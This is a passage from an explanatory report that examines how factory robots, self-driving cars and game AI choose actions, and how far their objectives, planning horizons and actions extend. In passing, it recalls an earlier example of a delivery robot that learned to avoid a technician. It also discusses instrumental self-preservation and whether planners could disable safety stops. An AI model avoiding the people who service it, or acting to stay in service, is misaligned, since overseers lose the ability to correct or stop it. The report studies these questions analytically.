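Factory robots also have safety functions that slow or stop the arm regardless of its program. In the Neuromeka cell, a laser scanner measures the space around the table, and a neural network estimates which parts are occupied. If objects take up more than 0.1% of the zone where the arm works, the arm stops. If they are only in the surrounding zone, 0.3 to 0.6 meters past the edge of the table, the arm slows to 70% of its normal speed. It resumes automatically when the worker leaves.

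Kim and colleagues present this monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. Certified systems typically use duplicate circuits so that a single fault doesn't disable the protection.

The main standard for such functions is ISO 10218, which appeared in a new edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its application and the finished cell, including the tools, task program and safeguards. A cell doesn't need a fence, because scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can also protect people. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years, absorbed a separate document on robots that work alongside people, and added cybersecurity requirements.

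Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Nelson Shea led the working group behind the revision and works for the manufacturer Universal Robots. The functions include limits on the arm's speed. If the arm's base moves on an additional axis, the manufacturer has to explain how to apply the speed limit to the combined motion.

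The standard also covers operating modes, including a manual high-speed mode. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program. In manual reduced-speed mode, the robot traditionally moves at no more than 250 millimeters per second, and someone can teach or test it from close by. ANSI says the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a removable key, and each position should allow only one mode. Access codes can replace the key.

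This kind of stop does not depend on the planner's objective. Like the delivery robot's steering-and-speed planner, the soldering robot's planner has no model of the stop system and no action that would disable it. Stops do reduce production time, and Kim and colleagues designed their monitor partly to avoid unnecessary ones. But the engineers, not the planner, weighed output against safety margins, and the robot works within the zones they chose.

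### Behavior trees

Neuromeka's scheduler is a state machine. Other robot programmers order tasks with a behavior tree, a format from video games. The robot's controller runs through the tree from the top, many times a second. Each branch returns success, failure or still running. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and fails as soon as one fails. A "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

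Here is a small tree for putting one part in a box:

- Fallback
  1. Check whether the part is in the box.
  2. Sequence
     - Fallback: check whether the gripper is holding the part; if not, pick it up.
     - Move to the box.
     - Open the gripper.
  3. Call an operator.

At the start, the part isn't in the box and the gripper is empty, so the robot picks the part up. On later passes the gripper is holding the part, so the robot moves to the box and lets go. On the next pass the part is in the box, so the whole tree returns success. If the part slips out on the way, the gripper check fails on the next pass and the robot goes back for it. If the robot can't pick the part up, it calls an operator.

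The robot changes what it does when circumstances change, which makes it look goal-directed, but it adapts only in ways the programmer wrote down. If someone moves the box half a meter to the left, the robot drops the part on the table where the box used to be, finds that the part isn't in the box, picks it up, and drops it in the same place again, because the tree has no branch for finding the box. The tree also doesn't estimate probabilities or compare outcomes. The robot tries picking before calling for help because the programmer put the branches in that order.

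A programmer could put an optimizer, such as a planner that finds the shortest path to the box, inside one of the branches. That branch would then maximize something, but the rest of the tree would still follow a fixed order.

### Applying the five questions to the cell

The soldering cell has several objectives. A planner may score paths by time or smoothness, a servo loop reduces an angle error, and the learned controllers reproduce the movements in their training data. No component combines these into one score. The objectives cover only the arms, the parts and the space around the table. The cell can only move its joints, gripper and soldering iron.

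The robot doesn't plan far ahead. The servo loop reacts to the current error, and a motion planner plans only to the end of a movement. The scheduler follows a list of steps without comparing alternatives, in a cycle that averages 159 seconds per motor. The robot repeats the same program on each new motor, so in a sense its task persists, but no part of it plans how to get more motors made tomorrow.

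Before automation, one operator at the factory ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, which took about 319 seconds per motor. Kim and colleagues calculated that with a robot doing the soldering, these jobs could run in parallel and the stage would take 160 to 176 seconds. The robot soldered more slowly than an experienced worker, who needs about 141 seconds, so the gain came from reorganizing the work. The people at the factory considered how the work was organized, but the robot had no option to change it.

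This description comes from the manufacturer, as most descriptions of factory robots do. It is good evidence about the cell's structure, since the engineers know what they built and the team reports its failures. One run of about five hours on the company's own line is weaker evidence of how reliable such cells are elsewhere. Many manufacturers publish much less about how their controllers work.

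### Vision-language-action models

A newer kind of controller, the vision-language-action model (VLA), replaces much of this hand-written structure with a neural network. The network takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bag in the box", and directly produces the robot's movements. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), developers usually start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations, and then fine-tune it for a particular job. For a VLA called π0, 50 to 200 demonstrations per task may be enough for fine-tuning. This model produces about one second of motion at a time, as a series of 50 small steps.

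Imitation training adjusts the network until its movements are close to the demonstrated ones. The finished network typically produces a movement without comparing the consequences of several plans, so it need not be an optimizer itself, even though an optimizer produced it.

Some developers then add reinforcement learning. In one method, RECAP, the robot practices, another model classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and the developers retrain the VLA on the successes. After several rounds, a robot folded laundry successfully more than 90% of the time. This training selects for outcomes, which the previous section gave as the best reason to expect maximizers, but here the only outcome is folded laundry.

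*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), published by Siemens, describes a factory robot in Erlangen, Germany, that had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and fit it into a box beside the main product. The team fine-tuned π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, on 2,535 demonstrations lasting about ten hours. They made the task harder in stages and required 70% success before each new round of data collection. The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents were left on top of the product, and in 23% the robot had picked up more than one bag.

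A person doing this job would shake the bag to settle its contents. The engineers left that step out, partly because the model has trouble with repetitive movements. It has no memory, so it can't keep track of how often it has shaken the bag. The lack of memory also makes it badly suited to pursuing a long-term plan.

Precision has been another weakness. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (Li and Chen, 2025) found that a fine-tuned π0 succeeded at about 60% of simple grasping tasks and misplaced objects by up to 2.2 centimeters. Newer models do better. *Facet-0* (2026) reports a placement accuracy of 0.5 millimeters for its own model, against about 5 millimeters for π0.5. On the soldering job, π0.5 did worse than Kim and colleagues' specialized controllers, but it had only the same few minutes of training data and might have done better with more.

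The best-known trial in 2026 took place at Mercedes-Benz and used Google DeepMind's latest VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced in November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5：奔驰工厂试点零件分拣成功率达96%* (2026) that humanoid robots using the model sorted metal brackets on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, with a 96% success rate. This was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the pace of the line. According to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), the head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, says the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance on the real line.

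Results on other tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox and 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model scored zero on both.

VLAs are also used in warehouses. The Polish company Nomagic says a VLA running at its customers' sites has roughly halved how often its robots need human help because of their own errors (Constantin 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). This is a relative improvement, so we can't tell from it how often the robots succeed.

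Some factory robots have much better published results, but it isn't always clear that a VLA produced them. In June 2026, several AgiBot G2 robots worked on an electronics inspection line during a six-day live stream. *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026) reports that they handled 17,625 pieces in more than 64 hours with 99.99% success, or about two failures, but does not name the control method.

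Industrial customers want success rates above 99%, according to a panel of manufacturers and investors in 虎嗅's *机器人进厂，99%的生死线到底卡在哪？* (2026). The panel put current vision-language-action models (VLAs) at about 60% when they generalize to new situations. It suggested using conventional methods for the simplest 30 to 40% of cases, a VLA for another 40 to 50%, and people for the rest. *ROSA* (2026) likewise predicts that robots in early "robot factories" will do known tasks while human operators deal with exceptions. Its example is Figure AI's humanoids, which handle sheet metal at BMW.

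Much of the conventional cell therefore stays in place around a VLA. Servo loops still drive the motors. Siemens fixed the box and bin in position and added lighting to make the scene more predictable. For the human demonstrations, its software converted the operator's hand movements into the 500 commands per second that the arms require, and added collision avoidance. ISO 10218 still applies to an industrial arm when a neural network determines its movements. But Part 2 of the standard excludes hazards that come from mounting a robot on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025), so a humanoid that moves around a factory needs further safeguards.

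VLAs mainly change the answer to one of the five questions, because the objective is no longer written in the program. Engineers have to infer from training and tests what the robot will do in a new situation. In other respects the robots remain limited for now, making short movements in a fixed workplace, often without memory. Developers are already starting to relax these limits. At Mercedes-Benz, a separate model called Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands.

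General language models can also help program a robot without controlling it directly. In 钛媒体's *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付*, the founder of MicroFactory, an automation startup, says that such models designed the control scheme for one customer project and a dedicated program then ran the job. The robot can then be as narrow as any conventional robot cell, while the system that programs it can take a much wider range of actions.

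## How self-driving cars choose what to do

Engineers can fix a factory robot's box and bin in place and stop the arm when someone comes near. A self-driving car has to work among people who move as they please, so it must predict what they will do and choose among many possible responses. It is therefore more likely than the soldering robot to be a maximizer.

For more than two decades, most developers divided driving among separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A perception module finds and classifies objects in the sensor data. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path and speed, and a control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In older designs, engineers wrote down exactly what the planning module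 should prefer.

### Baidu's Apollo planner

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail one such planner, which the Chinese company Baidu had used in dozens of cars since September 2017. By May 2018, the planner had driven about 68,000 kilometers.

The planner describes the road by distance along the lane, s, and sideways distance from a reference line. A path is then a function f(s) that gives the car's sideways position at each point. The planner places rows of sample points across the road ahead, joins them with smooth curves, and searches for the sequence of curves with the lowest total cost. The rows extend at least 8 seconds or 200 meters ahead. The cost of a path is

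path cost = smoothness cost + obstacle cost + guidance cost

The smoothness cost is

w₁ ∫ f′(s)² ds + w₂ ∫ f″(s)² ds + w₃ ∫ f‴(s)² ds

where the three terms penalize pointing away from the lane's direction, curving, and changing the curvature, and engineers choose the weights w. The obstacle cost is zero if the car stays far enough from an obstacle, rises as it gets closer, and becomes very large inside a safety buffer. The guidance cost is ∫ (f(s) − g(s))² ds, where g is the line the car would follow on an empty road, usually the center of the lane.

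Here is an example with invented weights and distances. A parked van sticks out into a wide lane, so that a car on the center line would just touch it. The planner compares two detours. Each moves the car sideways over 20 meters of road, holds it there for 20 meters, and brings it back over another 20. The small detour moves the car 0.5 meters and so clears the van by 0.5 meters, and the large one does the same with 1 meter. Let w₁ be 100 and the other two weights zero, and let the obstacle cost be 80 for each meter by which the clearance falls short of 1 meter. If the detours consist of straight segments, the costs are:

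| | Small detour | Large detour |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 100 × 0.025 = 2.5 | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Obstacle | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 80 × 0 = 0 |
| Guidance | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| Total | 50.8 | 43.3 |

The planner takes the large detour. If the engineers halved the obstacle rate to 40 per meter, the small detour's total penalty would fall to 30.8 and the planner would take that detour instead. The weights are exchange rates between comfort, clearance and lane position, much like the rate between damage and money in the Iron Dome example.

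Fan and colleagues treat traffic rules as hard constraints, so the planner may not run a red light no matter how much smoother the ride would be. Decisions about whether to yield to another car, overtake it or edge around it are negotiable. Because different lanes can have different rules, the planner finds the best trajectory for each candidate lane separately, then chooses among lanes using a cost function and safety rules.

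Apollo's planner minimizes a cost, but strictly speaking it doesn't maximize expected utility, because the published formula has no probabilities in it. The prediction module supplies a trajectory for each moving obstacle, and the planner measures the car's distance from that trajectory as if it were certain. Suppose a cyclist will probably ride straight on but has a 5% chance of swerving. A planner that minimized expected cost would count the swerve at 5% of its full cost. Apollo's formula leaves the swerve out, though a wide safety buffer gives some protection.

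### Why Apollo plans path and speed separately

A complete plan specifies where the car will be and when. Apollo's planner first chooses a path, then the car's speed at each moment. It scores speeds separately from paths, penalizing deviation from a reference speed, strong acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, and closeness to obstacles.

The split is meant to save computing time. With 100 candidate paths and 100 candidate speed profiles, a planner that handles them separately checks 200 candidates against each obstacle, instead of the 10,000 it would check if it tried every combination. Fan and colleagues wanted the car to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, and their planner took less than that on average. They point out that joint methods have to use coarser grids to finish in time, and so miss the best trajectory too.

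The disadvantage is that the best path can depend on the speed. In one example, the car and an oncoming vehicle are each traveling at 10 meters per second. If neither slows down, they will meet 40 meters ahead, so the planner chooses a path that moves the car aside there. It then chooses a speed for that path, slowing the car to 5 meters per second to pass. But at the lower speed, the car will meet the other vehicle at 30 meters. The planner therefore changes the path so that the car moves aside at 30 meters, and in the next round of planning, the car can speed up again by the 40-meter point.

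Repeating the two steps helped here, but it can also get stuck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, quickly or slowly, and that these are the total costs:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 9 |
| Right | 8 | 3 |

If the last plan was fast, the planner chooses the left path, and the best speed for that path is fast. It stays with this plan, which has a cost of 5, because it would have to change both path and speed at once to reach the plan with a cost of 3.

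Each half of the calculation is also approximate. The planner first finds a rough path on its grid, then smooths it with a faster method that searches only near that path. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the grid search almost never finds the true optimum. They also rule out some maneuvers in advance. For example, the car may not reverse on the road except when parking or in other specified situations.

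### Rulebooks

An engineer choosing Apollo's weights has to decide how much danger to accept for a given gain in comfort. nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, tried to avoid such decisions by ranking its rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. The production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering the law completely in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

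Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone around it. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above 45 kilometers per hour, and a rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Censi and colleagues don't forbid any outcome, because a car must still choose when all its options are terrible.

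A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-priority rule less badly.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the car's lane and four trajectories. In this simplified version, 1 means that the trajectory breaks the rule:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
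|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Longer than a |
| c: cross the boundary to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer than b |
| d: cross the boundary on a wider route | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose that avoiding blockage has the highest priority, short length has the lowest, and lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither taking priority over the other. All three passing trajectories beat a because they avoid the blockage. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. Trajectories b and c are incomparable because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and no higher-priority rule separates them. Trajectories b and d are incomparable for the same reason.

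Censi and colleagues leave this gap deliberately. They want regulators to set a few important priorities after public debate and leave the rest to manufacturers. But a car has to do something, so nuTonomy's developers add priorities until the planner has a total order. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance outranks lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Both orders keep every comparison in the original rulebook and add new ones.

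The team tried both versions on its Renault Zoe research platform, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first, but the path crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first.

In another test, adding one priority changed which lane the planner chose. The team gave the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching slowly. The car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 meters per second squared, so it needed almost 13 meters to stop. When a single rule covered all collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more room to brake before the impact. When the rules ranked a collision that was the car's own fault as worse than one caused by somebody else, the planner stayed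 in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

### Why a strict ranking has no utility function

Once developers have ranked every rule, the planner can compare any two trajectories, and its preferences are never circular. But if at least two rules are scored on a continuous scale, no utility function can represent the planner's ranking of trajectories.

Suppose a rulebook gives clearance priority over trajectory length. Let k be the clearance shortfall, the number of meters by which a trajectory passes too close to an obstacle, with any value between 0 and 1 possible. Suppose also that for every k the car could take a 100-meter trajectory or a 110-meter one, and that some utility function U represents the rulebook's ranking of these trajectories.

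1. For each k, the shorter trajectory is better, so U(k, 100) is greater than U(k, 110). Between these two utilities there is an interval of numbers.
2. A trajectory with a smaller shortfall is better than one with a larger shortfall, whatever their lengths. Both utilities for k = 0.2 must therefore be higher than both utilities for k = 0.3, and in general the intervals for different values of k can't overlap.
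3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, every k has a different fraction.
4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but no list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There aren't enough fractions to give each k its own, so U can't exist.

If the planner applies the same ranking to expected shortfalls and lengths, it violates the continuity axiom. For example, it ranks a shortfall of 0.2 with a length of 110 below a shortfall of 0.2 with a length of 100, but above a shortfall of 0.3 with a length of 100. No gamble between the best and worst of these options is exactly as good as the middle one, because the gamble is worse if it carries any chance of the larger shortfall and better if it carries none. As Bales noted, nobody has a true money pump against agents that violate continuity, so nuTonomy's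 designers didn't expose the car to a guaranteed loss by ranking its rules.

The impossibility disappears in software because computers store numbers with limited precision. If trajectories differ in length by at most 200 meters and the planner measures clearance in whole centimeters, a penalty of more than 200 per centimeter of shortfall, plus 1 per meter of length, reproduces the ranking. If the planner measures in millimeters, the penalty must be more than 200 per millimeter. At any fixed precision, the car acts as if it were maximizing a utility function, but with millimeter precision it would drive 200 meters further to gain one millimeter of clearance.

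Designers can prevent such absurd trades with thresholds. In nuTonomy's overtaking test, the clearance rule measured only how far the car fell short of a required distance. Every trajectory that kept that distance scored zero on this rule, so the car chose among them using the lower-priority rules.

### Waymo's driver, critic and validation layer

nuTonomy's developers could learn some thresholds and less important rules from data, but people wrote most of what the planner preferred. Newer systems learn far more. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, described its current design in December 2025. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* divides the driving model into three neural networks:

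- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers) and quickly locates the objects around the car.
- A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be clear but this model can prompt the car to turn around.
- A world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a trajectory.

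Waymo trains the decoder together with the two networks that feed it, which is called end-to-end training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains how this works. The decoder predicts what the driver did in a recorded situation. If the prediction is wrong, an error signal adjusts the decoder and then passes back to adjust the other two networks. In an older system, a programmer might have decided to record each vehicle's type, speed and turn signal, whereas Waymo's encoder learns which details help the decoder drive well.

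The next stage is reinforcement learning in a simulator, where another learned model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. The Critic checks for safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking, among other things, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). It also searches records of real trips for poor driving, and Waymo generates better responses to those situations to use as training data. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them.

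Waymo compares driving without a good Critic to students grading their own homework, but its driving model, simulator and Critic all derive from the same foundation model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving the foundation model helps all three. However, if the foundation model fails to recognize a hazard, the simulator may never generate it and the Critic may never penalize the car for ignoring it. The real trips provide a partial check because they contain hazards that the simulator did not have to generate.

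The car also has a validation layer, separate from the driving model, that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". It plays a similar role to Apollo's hard constraints, but it checks trajectories after another system has generated them. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, and it uses some signals from the world decoder. An error in the decoder could therefore affect both a trajectory and the check on it, so the layer's value depends on how much it can establish from other information.

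### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla uses a more unified design. In 2024 it replaced thousands of lines of handwritten rules with a single neural network. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described the current network in a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). The network takes in camera video, the navigation route, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In his example, the network has to reduce 30 seconds of input, or roughly two billion tokens (units of data), to two tokens.

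Elluswamy's main argument for this design is that people can't write down what they want from a driver. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), he shows a car approaching a large puddle on a two-way road. Normally a car should stay out of the oncoming lane, but here the driver can see a long way ahead and nobody is coming, so it makes sense to go around. An engineer using explicit penalties would have to set one for driving through a puddle and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the second would have to change with visibility, traffic and speed. Apollo's weights and nuTonomy's priorities both have this problem.

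In a post quoted by Teslarati, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that robots learn human values by training on human data. That can't be the whole explanation, because some human drivers are, as he says in his 2026 talk, dangerous for no good reason. Tesla has to decide which driving the network should copy, and it also uses reinforcement learning to improve on that driving. These decisions involve value judgments too, but the judgments are harder to find than a weight in a formula.

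The British company Wayve has pursued a similar approach since 2017. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees that the system takes in sensor data and outputs motion, with one very large neural network in between. Wayve trains the network on data from many countries and types of vehicle. When a bend hides oncoming traffic, the car edges forward until it can see, which Kendall attributes to training the network to predict what will happen next. He also says customers could choose a more assertive driving style. IoT Insider reports that Wayve now offers rides through Uber in London, with a licensed driver supervising.

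A learned driver can use maneuvers that the designers of a cost function might have excluded. Elluswamy shows a video of a Tesla that meets an oncoming car on a narrow mountain road in China and reverses a long way until there is room to pass. Apollo's planner could not have done this in normal road driving, because its constraints required the car to keep moving forward. Elluswamy says that Tesla had no training data from China when it first released this software there. He acknowledges that his videos are selected successes, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

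### The dispute over end-to-end driving

Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end system is hard to check because nobody can see how it makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such systems didn't meet the company's safety standard at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). The company also found that vision-language models are too slow for split-second reactions and poor at judging exact positions. Because Waymo's encoder outputs a list of objects, engineers can test whether it found every pedestrian without also judging the driving.

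Elluswamy replies that modular systems lose information at the boundaries between modules. A perception module might assign a 70% probability to a pedestrian but pass only the label "pedestrian" to the planner, which then can't take the uncertainty into account. He accepts that modular systems are easier to debug, but thinks their best possible performance is lower. Tesla's network can also output the positions of objects and explanations in ordinary language, which help engineers diagnose mistakes. But even if the explanations correctly describe what caused the network's decisions in 1,000 tests, they might not in the next case.

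Kendall objects to combining a learned system with a rule-based one, which he thinks can produce "the worst of both worlds". Strict rules may make the car refuse sensible maneuvers like the detour around the puddle, while loose rules add cost without preventing much. He still wants safety built into the architecture, and Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little.

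Other companies combine the two. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favor end-to-end learning, describe an NVIDIA design that switches from a learned driver to a conventional one if confidence in the learned driver drops. By September 2026, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, NVIDIA was presenting a version in which both systems propose a trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates them and picks one in real time. Volkswagen uses technology from Mobileye that also combines learned and rule-based parts. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's autonomous driving business, told Autocar in *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* that European regulators would not accept a fully end-to-end service. Tesla has since begun to offer its software in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania, but with a human driver supervising it.

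Much of the argument is about the meaning of "end-to-end". Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that the term refers to how developers train a system, so a system with several modules can qualify. By that definition, Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all use end-to-end training, and Understanding AI concludes that the companies exaggerate their differences. They also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Axios observes that the safety standards Waymo recommends would favor the company with the longest record, while Tesla and Wayve attract investors by promising a faster route.

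The most important disagreement here is whether something other than the driving network can reject its decisions. Tesla runs copies of its network on two chips that check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but both copies are likely to make the same misjudgments. A separate validator can catch some of these, at least where engineers can state what is forbidden. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Elluswamy's best examples are choices among legal and reasonably safe options, and Waymo also leaves most of those choices to a learned model.

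### What changes when the cost function moves into training

Apollo's planner calculates costs while the car drives, and it could not choose a path without its cost function. Waymo's Critic influenced the driving network during training, but the network doesn't need it to produce a trajectory, so deleting the Critic now would not change how the cars drive. The network may compare alternatives internally, but this method of training doesn't guarantee that it does.

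Developers usually train such a network in two stages, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain. The network first learns to imitate good human drivers. This produces natural driving in ordinary traffic but gives little guidance in rare emergencies, because there are few examples of them. Reinforcement learning then rewards results such as wider safety margins, smoother changes of speed and fewer human interventions. An early Wayve prototype learned partly from a safety driver's occasional corrections, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*.

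Reinforcement learning accounts for the probabilities that Apollo's formula leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 for braking hard and 100 for a collision. In the simulator, a ball sometimes rolls into the road, and once in every 200 times a child runs after it. The network can't tell when this will happen. Braking hard for every ball gives a penalty of 1 each time, while never braking gives an average penalty of 100/200 = 0.5, so training favors not braking. If a child appears once in every 50 times, the average penalty for never braking rises to 2, and training favors braking.

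How often an event occurs in the simulator serves as its probability in the expected utility formula, and developers control that frequency. Elluswamy says that a random sample of driving would be mostly dull highway travel, so Tesla deliberately collects unusual situations. If children chase balls ten times as often in training as on real roads, the network will learn to brake as if the danger were ten times as great. The training process can thus come closer to maximizing expected utility than Apollo's planner did, even though the car it produces may simply have learned to brake for balls.

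A learned preference is also harder to change. An Apollo engineer could raise the obstacle weight and work out how the car would respond to the parked van. Tesla and Waymo have to adjust the training data or rewards, retrain the network and test the result. Tesla keeps records of past failures for these tests. After one version passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, the team ran a newer network in a simulation of the same scene, and it left more room.

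Finally, the score can cover a longer period than the car plans for. Tesla's simulator can generate six minutes of consistent video, and Elluswamy proposes using it to train cars to avoid collisions over very long drives. A network that outputs only its next steering and acceleration commands could learn to act now in ways that raise its score minutes later, just as the delivery robot learned to avoid the technician. So far, Tesla's system seems weak at this. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that it is excellent at handling what is immediately around the car, but often moves too late into the lane it will need for a turn.

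### How far each design's objective extends

The five questions from the start of the report give similar answers for all these cars, with some differences in detail:

| | Apollo (2018) | nuTonomy rulebooks (2019) | Waymo | Tesla and Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Separate costs for path and speed, within traffic rules | About 15 ranked rules | Several training scores, plus limits set by the validation layer | Imitation and several training scores |
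| Part of the world covered | Lanes, obstacles and predicted traffic | Whatever the rules measure, mainly the car and nearby road users | The road scene | The road scene |
| Actions considered | Paths and speeds in a few lanes | Trajectories the planner can generate | Trajectories that pass validation | Steering and acceleration |
| Planning horizon | At least 8 seconds or 200 meters | The length of a trajectory | The length of a trajectory | The next action, perhaps with prediction inside the network |
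| Persistence | Until the destination | Until the destination | Until the destination | Until the destination |

The answers are most certain for Apollo, because its cost function is public. For the learned systems, the entries on objectives describe what developers reward, but a network may have learned a slightly different objective that earned the same scores. Nothing in Waymo's list of what the Critic checks would reward a car for staying in service or influencing the company that runs it. This makes broader goals unlikely but doesn't rule them out.

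The rulebook is unusual because its narrow scope comes only from the rules people put in it. Censi and colleagues note that the method applies outside driving. A company could add a rule that penalizes hours out of service. As with the delivery robot's steering-and-speed planner, the rule would change little unless the car's planner could also take relevant actions, such as sending messages to the depot.

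Tesla is already applying its approach to systems other than cars. Elluswamy's 2026 talk covers the humanoid robot Optimus and "digital Optimus", software that controls a computer's mouse and keyboard based on what is on the screen. The car's network can only move the car, but a similar network with a mouse and keyboard could send email, spend money or change other software.

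## How game-playing programs choose what to do

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, whereas nobody can fully write down what makes a good drive. Games should therefore suit an expected utility maximizer better than driving does, and programs built to win at chess or Go do come closer to being one than any robot or car described so far.

Dill (2013), in *What is Game AI?*, argues that the programs that control characters in commercial games should give the player a particular experience rather than maximize their own chance of success. In the original *Warcraft*, a strategy game from 1994, the program waited for a fixed time and then created enemy soldiers just out of the player's sight. It kept adding them until the player's defenses had almost collapsed. A program that maximized its chance of victory would have continued, but this one stopped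 so that the player could win.

### Characters that follow rules and plans

Many game characters run on finite state machines, like the scheduler in the soldering cell. A guard might have three states (patrol, attack and flee) and rules such as "if you are patrolling and see the player, attack". Three states allow six transitions and twenty allow 380, so programmers soon lose track. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) recalls that the developers of one game decided late that characters should turn on the lights when they entered a dark room, and had to revisit the state machine inside every goal.

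*Halo 2*, a shooter from 2004, used a behavior tree, the format that some robot programmers later borrowed. Isla (2005), in *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, describes a tree of about 50 behaviors. Most branches work like the fallbacks in the box-packing robot's tree, with the behaviors listed in order of priority. Other games gave each behavior a numerical score and ran the highest. Isla found that developers could tune such scores for two or three options, but hardly for twenty, especially when they wanted a specific rule such as "fight, unless the player drives up in a vehicle". On a list, that rule takes one extra entry:

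1. If the player is in a vehicle, get in.
2. Fight.
3. Get into a nearby vehicle.

Characters in *Halo 2* also protect themselves when they are hurt or meet a frightening enemy. This behavior is a branch that a programmer wrote and a level designer can remove, whereas the instrumental convergence claim is that self-preservation would follow from almost any goal. Designers give each group of characters a "style" that lists permitted and forbidden behaviors. Aggressive styles forbid self-preservation, and defensive styles forbid charging and searching.

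The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooter, are more goal-directed. Each has a set of goals with priorities and a set of actions with conditions, effects and costs. The program takes the highest-priority goal it can satisfy and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that achieves it. Orkin's example is a hungry character who can order a pizza at a cost of 2 or bake a pie at a cost of 8, so she orders the pizza. If she had no cash and first had to drive to the bank, and we assigned that drive a cost of 7, the pizza plan would cost 9 and she would bake the pie.

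This planner adapts in ways the box-packing robot's behavior tree could not. If the player holds a door shut, a soldier tries to open it, then kicks it, then dives through a window. But the planner can only combine actions the designers supplied. Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier shot at the player and the assassin leapt down from a wall. The rat could not attack, so it kept patrolling.

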